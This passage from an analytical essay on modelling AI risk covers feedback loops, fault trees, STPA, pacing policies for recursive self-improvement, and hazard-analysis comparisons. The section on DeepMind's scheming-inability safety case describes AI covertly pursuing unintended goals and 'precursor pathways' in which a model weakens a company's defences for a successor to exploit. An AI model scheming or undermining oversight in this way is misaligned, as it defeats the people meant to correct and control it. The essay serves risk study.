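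They estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time software efficiency grows 2.7-fold. They also assume an r of about one, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Under these assumptions, progress accelerates by itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet this threshold.

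The actual figure seems to be lower. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Early in 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8, studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

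This is the best evidence that the software loop is not yet self-sustaining, but it isn't strong. If r were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and a gain of 9% would just exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit per point to be rising, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. An average over 16 points could therefore understate the benefit of the latest few.

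Other measurements that they collect point upward, but none of them measures the whole loop:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gain, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | Rose about 8-fold |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% in April 2026 |
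| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI coding tools | Grew 100-fold in six months |

An engineer who produces eight times as much code may make less than eight times as much progress, because some of the code may be less useful and the engineer may still have to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it eight times as fast. The project then takes 65% of its original time, so research is only about 1.5 times as fast.

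Google measured the whole process of AI research at its laboratory, Google DeepMind, and found no significant end-to-end acceleration, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation. If that is right, the extra progress came through the economic loops.

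In an interview published the following month, on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) covered the interview.

The two statements could both be true. In the growth model, ideas keep getting harder to find, so a laboratory needs increasing research effort to keep a steady pace. AI could supply much of that extra effort, and so account for much of the recent progress, without making progress any faster. The loop may also have strengthened after Google completed its report. A capability index that began to rise faster while compute grew at its usual rate would be better evidence of this than either statement.

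### What a six-week delay changes

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. In December 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

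The gap between six weeks and three days makes sense in a growth model. Tadepalli places the group's 2025 model in the same family as Jones's model, in which progress depends on accumulated research. Delaying one training run doesn't remove any of that research, and people and existing AI systems keep adding to it. The company mainly loses the extra help the new AI model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

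That loss depends on how much better the new model would be at research:

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Days lost through a six-week delay |
|---|---|
| 6% faster | 2.4 |
| 20% faster | 7 |
| 50% faster | 14 |
| Twice as fast | 21 |

These figures assume that the company would otherwise have used the new model throughout the six weeks, and that nothing else changes. On this simple calculation, a postponement of two to three days implies that the new model speeds up research by about 5% to 8%. The same delay would gain more time if each new model sped up research much more. But a delay at one company does little to postpone dangerous capabilities if a rival is about to develop them first.

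Stopping all research for six weeks would have a much larger effect. If progress depended only on the software loop, everything that followed would happen six weeks later. If the supply of chips kept growing during the pause, the company would have more compute when it resumed and could make up some of the lost time.

A fault tree with the event "company delays training" could not distinguish between these cases, because the result depends on which activities stop and how much they contribute to later research. The estimate of two to three days also doesn't measure the whole value of the delay. Anthropic gains six weeks to work on security and alignment before it trains the model, which could reduce the danger even if the next advance arrives almost on schedule.

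## Whether a step inside a loop is still necessary

Some safety arguments try to show that a disaster cannot happen because a necessary step is missing. Fault trees support this reasoning when the step belongs to every minimal cut set, because the top event cannot happen without it. If the step appears in only one of several minimal cut sets, it is an INUS condition, and blocking it leaves the other routes to the top event open.

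AI developers use the same reasoning in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reports that developers mainly argue from inability, claiming that their systems are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Analysts work out which capabilities a catastrophe would require, draw them as an acyclic graph, and test the system for them.

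Google DeepMind published such a case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, covering scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the argument is that a scheming AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. Tests suggested that the model lacked at least one of these.

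The six reviewers doubted that stealth was necessary. One of their examples was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, without any stealth. The other was a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, which is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both accidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, but a deliberate saboteur might still have to hide.

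That objection could apply to any fault tree. Loops add another difficulty, because a step can be necessary and yet missing only for now.

### Three kinds of necessity

A static fault tree does not distinguish between three claims about a step in a loop:

- **The step is necessary to start the loop.** A company with neither capability nor resources needs a push from outside, such as a lucky discovery or a government grant. Once the loop is running, it needs neither.
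- **The step is necessary to keep the loop going.** A lucky discovery can give a company its first capable system before it has any customers. But unless that system brings in money, the company cannot keep replacing its chips.
- **The step is necessary by a given date.** Without it, the loop reaches the same point later.

The two-stock model of the AI loop illustrates the third claim. Suppose that a dangerous training run requires three times the company's present resources. At the original rates, with no limit on resources, the company reaches that level in 11 years. A grant that doubled its resources today would shorten the wait to about seven years. The grant is therefore necessary for a dangerous run within the next ten years, but a dangerous run will eventually be possible without it.

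### Absent today, supplied by the loop later

This company cannot afford the dangerous run today, and an analyst who entered that fact in a fault tree would get a probability of zero for the top event. If no outside money arrives, that result is correct for 11 years. It then becomes wrong, because the company has earned enough from its own products to pay for the run.

*Safety Cases* (2024) allows for some change of this kind. Its standard inability argument includes the premise that an AI system will remain incapable even as it learns or developers modify it while in use. But a loop can also produce a successor that has the missing ability. According to the external review, Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro sets an alert threshold for each critical level of capability. If a model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of tests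 will reach the critical level.

The reviewers point out that developers are working to add many of the missing abilities, because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make AI more useful. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks the same safety case for a coding agent and predicts that any future version will drop the argument from inability.

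A model that lacks a necessary ability can also help a later model that has it. The reviewers describe "precursor pathways", in which an AI weakens a company's defences, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and its successor exploits the weakness. Testing each model's abilities separately would not reveal such a pathway.

### Stopping growth without preventing an event

The opposite can also happen: every step in the loop still takes place, but growth stops. Suppose a regulator limits how much the company may spend on research. This lowers *a*, the rate at which resources create capability in the two-stock model:

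| Value of *a* | Loop gain | Long-run growth per year | Years until resources triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.25 | 10% | 11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 4.5% | 22 |
| 0.15 | 1.13 | 1.2% | 75 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | −2.7% | Never |

In the last row, resources rise by about 15% over four years and then shrink. The company still trains and sells models, so the fault tree does not change.

To stop growth, the regulator has to weaken a link by more than 1 − 1/g, where g is the loop gain. This threshold is about 56% for a gain of 2.25 and about 17% for a gain of 1.2.

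If there are several loops, the strength of one can determine whether another is necessary. In the earlier example, the three channels had strengths of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, which added up to 1.1, just enough for progress to accelerate. Blocking any one channel would stop the acceleration. But if the software channel strengthened from 0.6 to 0.9, the total would be 1.4, and blocking either of the other two would leave it above one, so neither would still be necessary.

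Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose weakening a link by capping the share of compute that companies use for research into AI capabilities. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute this way, so a 15% cap would cut that use by about three quarters. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They therefore expect the loop to keep growing, but more slowly, as in the middle rows of the table.

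How much a cap achieves depends on how AI progress works. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which better algorithms come from experiments that need compute. If compute grows half as fast in this model, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A continuing supply of new chips is therefore necessary to maintain the usual rate of progress. But the model assumes that software cannot drive an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, and estimates of r are meant to assess whether it can.

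### Feedback vertex sets

An engineer can prevent the top event of a fault tree by blocking at least one event in every minimal cut set. For a system with loops, the nearest equivalent is to control at least one variable in every loop. A set of variables that includes at least one from every loop is called a feedback vertex set.

Removing either capability or resources is enough to break the AI loop. If AI also improves AI research directly, there is a second loop that does not pass through resources. Removing capability would then break both loops, but removing resources would break only the first.

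Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics and control at feedback vertex sets. I*, proved that if the same system runs twice from different starting points, and the variables in the feedback vertex set eventually follow the same course in both runs, then all the other variables must do so too. Fiedler (2015), in *Dynamics of regulatory networks*, notes that observing only the variables in the feedback vertex set is therefore enough to determine the whole network's long-run behaviour.

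The theorem also provides a way to control the system. Holding a variable at a chosen value cuts the arrows leading into it, because its usual causes no longer affect it. Doing this to every variable in a feedback vertex set leaves a system without loops, which has only one long-run behaviour. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) gives the example of a 21-variable model of the body clock in mice, where controlling seven variables determines the long-run behaviour of the other 14.

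The two-stock model with a limit on resources has one steady state in which the company has nothing and another in which its resources are 10 and its capability is 15. If a regulator held resources at 10, capability would approach 15 from any starting level. If the regulator held them at zero, capability would eventually disappear, but it would take three and a half years to fall by half. The theorem covers only the long run, and the company could do serious damage before then.

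Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016), in *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*, set out the theorem's conditions:

- **Decay.** Each variable must have a tendency to fall that gets stronger as the variable rises, as when a larger stock of chips loses more chips to wear each year.
- **Smoothness.** The rates of change must vary smoothly, without sudden jumps.
- **Limits.** No variable may grow forever. The two-stock model without a limit on resources fails this condition.

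Zañudo and colleagues extended the method to systems with outside influences, which the controller must also hold fixed. In the AI loop, a lucky discovery could still raise capability even if resources were held at zero.

The full feedback vertex set is necessary only if the method has to work for every set of equations that fits the diagram. Someone who knows the equations may need fewer variables. In the mouse model, five of the seven were enough. For a model of fruit fly development, the general method required controlling 52 variables, but Zañudo and colleagues found that 16 were enough.

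The general method required control of 1% to 18% of the variables in gene networks, but 71% to 87% of the members in four networks of relationships within organisations. A risk diagram in which almost everything affects everything else could be as hard to control as the organisational networks.

A feedback vertex set also doesn't depend on gain, so it is the same for an AI loop with a gain of 2.25 as for one with a gain of 0.75, which would fade without any control. Gates and Rocha (2016), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, found that two other methods based only on a network's diagram sometimes selected too many variables and sometimes too few. When the theorem's conditions hold, a feedback vertex set always includes enough variables, although it can include more than a particular model needs. The theorem also assumes that the diagram includes every loop.

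### When every step has a date

Unrolling the loop makes the meaning of "necessary" clear again. In the earlier three-cycle tree, a company that receives no outside push needs all six links to hold, so each link is necessary at its own date.

This is a good reply to the objection that loops make the idea of a necessary step meaningless. It also suggests repairing an argument from inability by giving it an expiry date. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case similarly recommend that developers justify how long such a case remains valid and state what behaviour would invalidate it.

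But the reply is weaker when the tree includes outside pushes. The three-cycle tree then has seven minimal cut sets, and no event belongs to all of them, so no single event is necessary. A dated step can also be necessary for an outcome to happen on schedule but not for it to happen at all. Suppose the company in the two-stock model loses all its revenue for a year and then recovers. The lost revenue breaks the chain in the unrolled tree, but in the two-stock model the company keeps most of its chips and cash, and its resources triple after 12.6 years instead of 11.

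The same issue arises with the legal speed limit on AI that improves AI, which Amodei has proposed in the essay announcing Anthropic's six-week delay. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to develop the next one. The step "the newest model does AI research" would be absent throughout each waiting period.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that superintelligence would arrive only 126 days later because researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse. It estimates that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily, would delay it by 37 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both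 estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement on a delay of months is not independent confirmation.

### What a test should measure

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (LessWrong users elifland and romeo, 2026) compares policies that act on different parts of the loop. A freeze bars companies from using AI above a certain capability level for AI research, a cap limits the compute for that research, and a lag requires companies to use older models. Each policy needs a different kind of test.

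For a freeze, the test has to detect whether a capability is present, with a margin for growth. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. If a company tests its models every six months and needs three more months to respond, the time horizon could grow more than fourfold before it responds, so the company would have to set its alert below a quarter of the dangerous level. If the doubling time halved, the alert would have to be at about one eighteenth of that level. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares waiting for the threshold to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected.

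A cap requires measuring how compute affects progress. A company could give randomly chosen research teams less compute and compare their results with other teams'. Larsen and Dean want auditors to verify how companies divide their compute, which would show whether a company obeys the cap but not how much the cap slows research. A yes-or-no test of whether AI contributes to AI research would be even less useful, since it already does. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, objects that people often treat recursive self-improvement "as a binary when in fact it is a broad spectrum of activities".

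To assess a lag, researchers need to know how long each trip round the loop takes and how much slower research is with the older model. They also need to update these measurements regularly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger computing projects take longer to complete, so the delay in the economic loop may grow even as AI makes software research faster.

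## Which methods find more hazards, and which can be checked

Supporters of STPA say it finds hazards that fault trees and other older methods miss. Several teams have tested this by applying two or more methods to the same system, and the results depend partly on who ran the test. People who rely on an analysis also need a way to check it.

### Trials by STPA's developers

In the opening chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson writes that the causes STPA identifies are a "superset" of those found by other techniques. Much of the early evidence came from studies by people who had helped develop the method. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues summarise two of these studies in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017).

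In the first, Fleming and colleagues analysed a procedure that lets aircraft over the ocean change altitude where radar-based rules would otherwise forbid it. They found 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses. In the second, Ishimatsu and colleagues examined a Japanese unmanned spacecraft that carries supplies to the International Space Station. Using STPA, they found all the causes in the fault trees used to certify the spacecraft, along with others involving software and design.

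Neither study separates the effect of the method from the effect of the people who used it. A second team would probably find some hazards the first team missed, whatever method it used, and people who develop a method are likely to be unusually good at using it.

Leveson acknowledges very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP, the usual method in the chemical industry. A HAZOP team goes through a plant and asks what would happen if a quantity departed from its intended value, for example if a pipe had no flow. She considers a 2022 trial at a fertiliser plant the most useful comparison so far. John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with her, appears to be a co-author of the trial.

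Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team recommended 436 actions. It overlooked the need to cut off a gas supply when one of the plant's units shut down, and this contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team later analysed the same system using only information from before the plant opened, without knowing about the fire, and found the cause. The STPA team had less than half as many people and took less than half the time.

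This is impressive, but the trial's design favoured STPA. If the HAZOP team had foreseen the fire, the company would probably have prevented it, so any fire that happened was likely to be one HAZOP had missed. A fairer trial would also count how many of the 436 actions the STPA team recommended. Leveson says both methods found common physical problems such as blocked valves, but gives no count.

### Independent comparisons

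Sulaman and colleagues ran their own comparison because STPA's developers had been involved in the earlier ones. They analysed a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. One researcher applied STPA. Another, who had not seen the results, applied failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst considers how each component could fail and what would happen next. The two analyses took about the same time.

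STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, for a total of 30 distinct hazards. Eight appeared only in the FMEA, including an attacker imitating one of the car's sensors and the car failing to switch from automatic to manual braking, which had the FMEA's joint-highest risk score. The hazards that only STPA found include three ways a false signal could make the car brake unnecessarily.

These results contradict the claims that STPA finds everything older methods find and more, and that older methods cannot find software errors. Both methods found many software errors. STPA explained hazards better, especially those caused by late, missing or corrupted signals. But only one person used each method, so the differences could come from the analysts. Carlucci and colleagues expect results to vary even between analysts who all use STPA.

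Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, found little practical advantage in using STPA to analyse a backup cooling system for spent fuel at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant. The plant's existing risk model combined a fault tree with an FMEA and an analysis of human error. STPA found all 40 component failures listed in the FMEA and scenarios similar to the model's four operator errors.

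STPA described the human errors in more detail. The existing model had a single event for operators who do not recognise that they need the system or do not manage to operate it. In one STPA scenario, this happens because an operator follows the wrong procedure and connects the pump to an empty tank. Even so, Koivisto concluded that the method seemed to offer little benefit for the extra time it took. But the cooling system has no automatic control, so Koivisto could not test STPA on the software problems for which its developers recommend it.

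For systems that contain a lot of software, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, another established method. Leveson attributes STPA's weaker results in other published comparisons to their design, because they often use inexperienced STPA teams and very simple systems. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving the same complicated system to several trained teams per method.

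### Does a longer list mean better coverage?

The number of hazards depends partly on how the analyst divides them up. Koivisto notes that an analyst can greatly change the number of STPA scenarios by combining similar causes or keeping them separate.

The same problem affects the collision study. Sulaman and colleagues report that both methods found 13 of the hazards and that STPA alone found nine. Their detailed list, however, shows 11 STPA hazards that match something in the FMEA and 11 that do not. The counts differ because two of the STPA hazards each match two narrower FMEA hazards, so the 11 matching STPA hazards correspond to 13 FMEA hazards.

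The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analysts missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Counted in STPA's units, FMEA found 19 hazards, and STPA found 11 of those, or 58%. If STPA found 58% of all the hazards in the system, and it found 22, the total is about 38, eight more than the two methods found together. The true total is probably higher, because both methods are likely to find the obvious hazards.

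Analysts can check coverage more directly if they first list the conditions that matter. *An STPA Primer* does this for a train door controller, using four conditions: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is at a platform, and whether someone is in the doorway. These give 16 combinations. Leaving the doors shut is hazardous in five: the four in which the train is stopped in an emergency, and the one in which it is stopped at a platform with no emergency but with someone in the doorway.

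Software can check that the analyst's rules cover every combination of the listed conditions and do not conflict, but it cannot detect a condition the analyst left out. In the primer's example, "open" and "closed" may seem to describe a door completely until someone remembers that it can be partly open.

### Joining STPA to fault trees

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, compared six methods for analysing digital controls in nuclear plants. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes EPRI's test on an emergency cooling system as a blind study of which methods could identify an accident. *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee* (2015), from the American nuclear regulator (NRC), reports EPRI's conclusion that no single method was sufficient. The main approaches EPRI compared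 were event trees, two forms of FMEA, and STPA.

EPRI's work led to HAZCADS, a hybrid of fault trees and STPA that Williams and Clark (2019) describe in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*. Fault trees show which combinations of failures matter, but they are poor at revealing new kinds of failure in digital equipment, which STPA does well. In HAZCADS, analysts draw the control structure and use STPA to list hazardous control actions, such as a command that comes too late. They also draw an ordinary fault tree of the equipment, add the hazardous actions to it as basic events, and find the cut sets.

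The feedback loops stay in the control diagram. Only the harmful actions that they might produce enter the tree, so the tree remains acyclic.

Williams and Clark tried this on an imaginary system that supplies water to two steam generators in a nuclear plant. The top event is that both generators lose their supply.

| Type of cut set | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failures only | 36 | 14% |
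| Equipment failures and hazardous control actions | 120 | 47% |
| Hazardous control actions only | 100 | 39% |

The original fault tree had only the first 36 cut sets. Ten new causes for each generator could account for all 220 new ones, so the sevenfold increase may overstate the gain in coverage. If six equipment failures could stop the water to each generator, and STPA added ten hazardous control actions for each, the number of pairs would rise from 6 × 6 = 36 to 16 × 16 = 256.

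In the exercise, eight of the 18 digital components did not appear in any cut set, so a plant with a limited cybersecurity budget could concentrate on protecting the other ten. HAZCADS does not assign probabilities to the cut sets, so it cannot show which of the 256 is most likely.

*Redundancy-guided System-theoretic Hazard and Reliability Analysis* (Bao, Shorthill and Zhang, 2020) presents a related method from Idaho National Laboratory that focuses on safety systems with several copies of the same equipment. STPA helps identify software errors that could affect all the copies, and the fault tree shows whether such an error would disable the whole system. Analysts can then estimate the system's reliability.

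A shared software error can disable every copy at once, as cost pressure disabled the defences at Bhopal, but its probability is hard to measure. The NRC minutes describe a test in which researchers put the control system of a reactor's test loop through 10,000 simulated runs. In one run it failed to give a shutdown signal, and about 100 repeats of the same case did not reproduce the failure. By standard statistics, one failure in 10,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000. The test also did not cover failures of the hardware and operating system.

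### World3's record

Researchers have compared one famous system dynamics forecast with decades of data. World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), simulates how population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources affect one another through feedback loops. In its "standard run", growth continues into the 21st century, then population and industry collapse as resources run short.

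In 2008 Graham Turner compared the model with data from 1970 to 2000. The data followed the standard run more closely than two runs with better outcomes. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared four runs with newer data, and two fitted best. One assumes twice the original resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline.

This is a respectable record for a model from 1972, but it mostly tests the period of growth. The runs differ little until about 2020, so earlier data cannot show which ending is right. The two-stock AI model had the same problem with its limit on resources.

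*The Limits to Growth* presented the runs of its World3 model as general tendencies, not exact predictions. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, but makes it harder to say which observations would prove the model wrong.

### A simulation inside a fault tree

Another kind of hybrid uses a simulation to supply a fault tree's probabilities. Zahra Mohaghegh, Reza Kazemi and Ali Mosleh combined the two in 2009 to study how an airline's organisation affects maintenance safety. In their model, system dynamics represents slow changes and feedback, such as the effects of management decisions on staff. A Bayesian network represents uncertain influences on people's work, and event diagrams and fault trees show how the resulting errors could lead to an accident.

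Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident requires a mechanic to make a serious mistake and an inspector to miss it. The simulation shows their workload rising over five years, which makes both errors more common:

| Year | Chance of a mistake | Chance that the inspector misses it | Accidents per million jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2% | 40 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 4% | 160 |

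The fault tree is the same each year, but the risk rises 16-fold. If the analyst had kept the first year's probabilities, the tree would still show ten accidents per million jobs in year five. Drawing the simulation and the tree separately also makes the simulation easier to check. The airline can compare the predicted error rates with its maintenance records every year, long before it has enough accidents to test the predicted accident rate.

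The analyst still has to decide how workload affects errors. If accidents or near misses would lead the airline to hire more staff, the analyst also has to feed the tree's results back into the next year of the simulation.

### Static models updated often

Loops create a similar choice for people who model AI risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and concentrates on AI-assisted cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and some kinds of loss of control. One of the two approaches it compares uses Bayesian networks to estimate whether a risk has crossed a threshold at which a government or company should act.

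A standard Bayesian network cannot directly represent a loop, so analysts have to extend it, for instance with copies of its variables for different points in time, rules for how defenders respond to attacks, or explicit feedback between attack and defence. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible but warn that it substantially increases the number of parameters and the uncertainty.

The number of possible pairwise correlations grows even faster than the number of parameters. In the unrolled AI loop, the three-cycle tree has six links, which form 15 pairs, while the ten-cycle tree has 20 links, which form 190. Most current models assume that parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified because, for instance, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

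The alternative is to keep the model static and update it often. Workshop participants generally agreed that maintainers should update a model when new evidence appears, not only on fixed dates. For example, a developer might release a much more capable AI system, or attackers might use a new technique. Maintainers can more easily see which parameters to revise if they have recorded the assumption behind each one, the evidence for it and their confidence in it.

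This approach is sensible when data are scarce, because every number describes the present and may be checkable. But frequent updates take a lot of resources, and participants worried that the field doesn't have enough to keep up. At its recent rate, METR's time horizon grows almost sevenfold between annual updates but only about 1.6-fold between quarterly ones.

Updating a static model also does not help with decisions that take a long time to carry out, such as restricting a company's computing power. Even a fully updated model describes only today's systems, so a regulator also needs to forecast growth, and that forecast depends on the feedback loop.

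### Several models or one

Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at the workshop that analyzing AI risk requires several models, partly because governments ask different questions. A government trying to find out whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold needs a model that is clear about cases close to the threshold. A government choosing between safeguards needs a model that accurately represents how each one reduces the risk.

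The other reason is that analysts don't know which model is right. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, analysts can have more confidence in the result, and if the answers differ, analysts can see which assumptions matter. Models can also give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safeguard works best, which may be enough for a decision. Weather forecasters already combine models, giving more weight to those that predict better.

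AI forecasters cannot yet weight models of catastrophe in this way, because there have been no catastrophes to test them against. They can check individual parts of a model. In one kind of experiment, researchers give novice hackers access to an AI system and measure how much it helps them, then compare the result with the risk model's estimate. This tests one link in the model, but not whether the model includes all the important links.

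Many workshop participants doubted that current data justify complicated models, which can give a false sense of accuracy. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's results remain stable when its inputs change. If a large change in one parameter hardly affects the result, an error in that parameter may not matter much. They add that a model with stable results can still be inaccurate.

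The Boolean model of the AI loop shows that a stable result can be misleading. The version that starts from "C false" passes the test only because it leaves out the loop, so its result stays at 19% whatever the probability of link b. The version that starts from "C true", which is correct for a company that already has capable systems, gives a result that rises from 19% to 55% as that probability rises from zero to one.

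Adding more models does not correct this error if they all leave out the same loop. Suppose three acyclic models give 19% and one model of the running loop gives 37%, its result when b has a probability of one half. Their average is 23.5%, much closer to the wrong answer than to the right one. An analyst would learn more by investigating why the fourth model's result differs than by taking the average.
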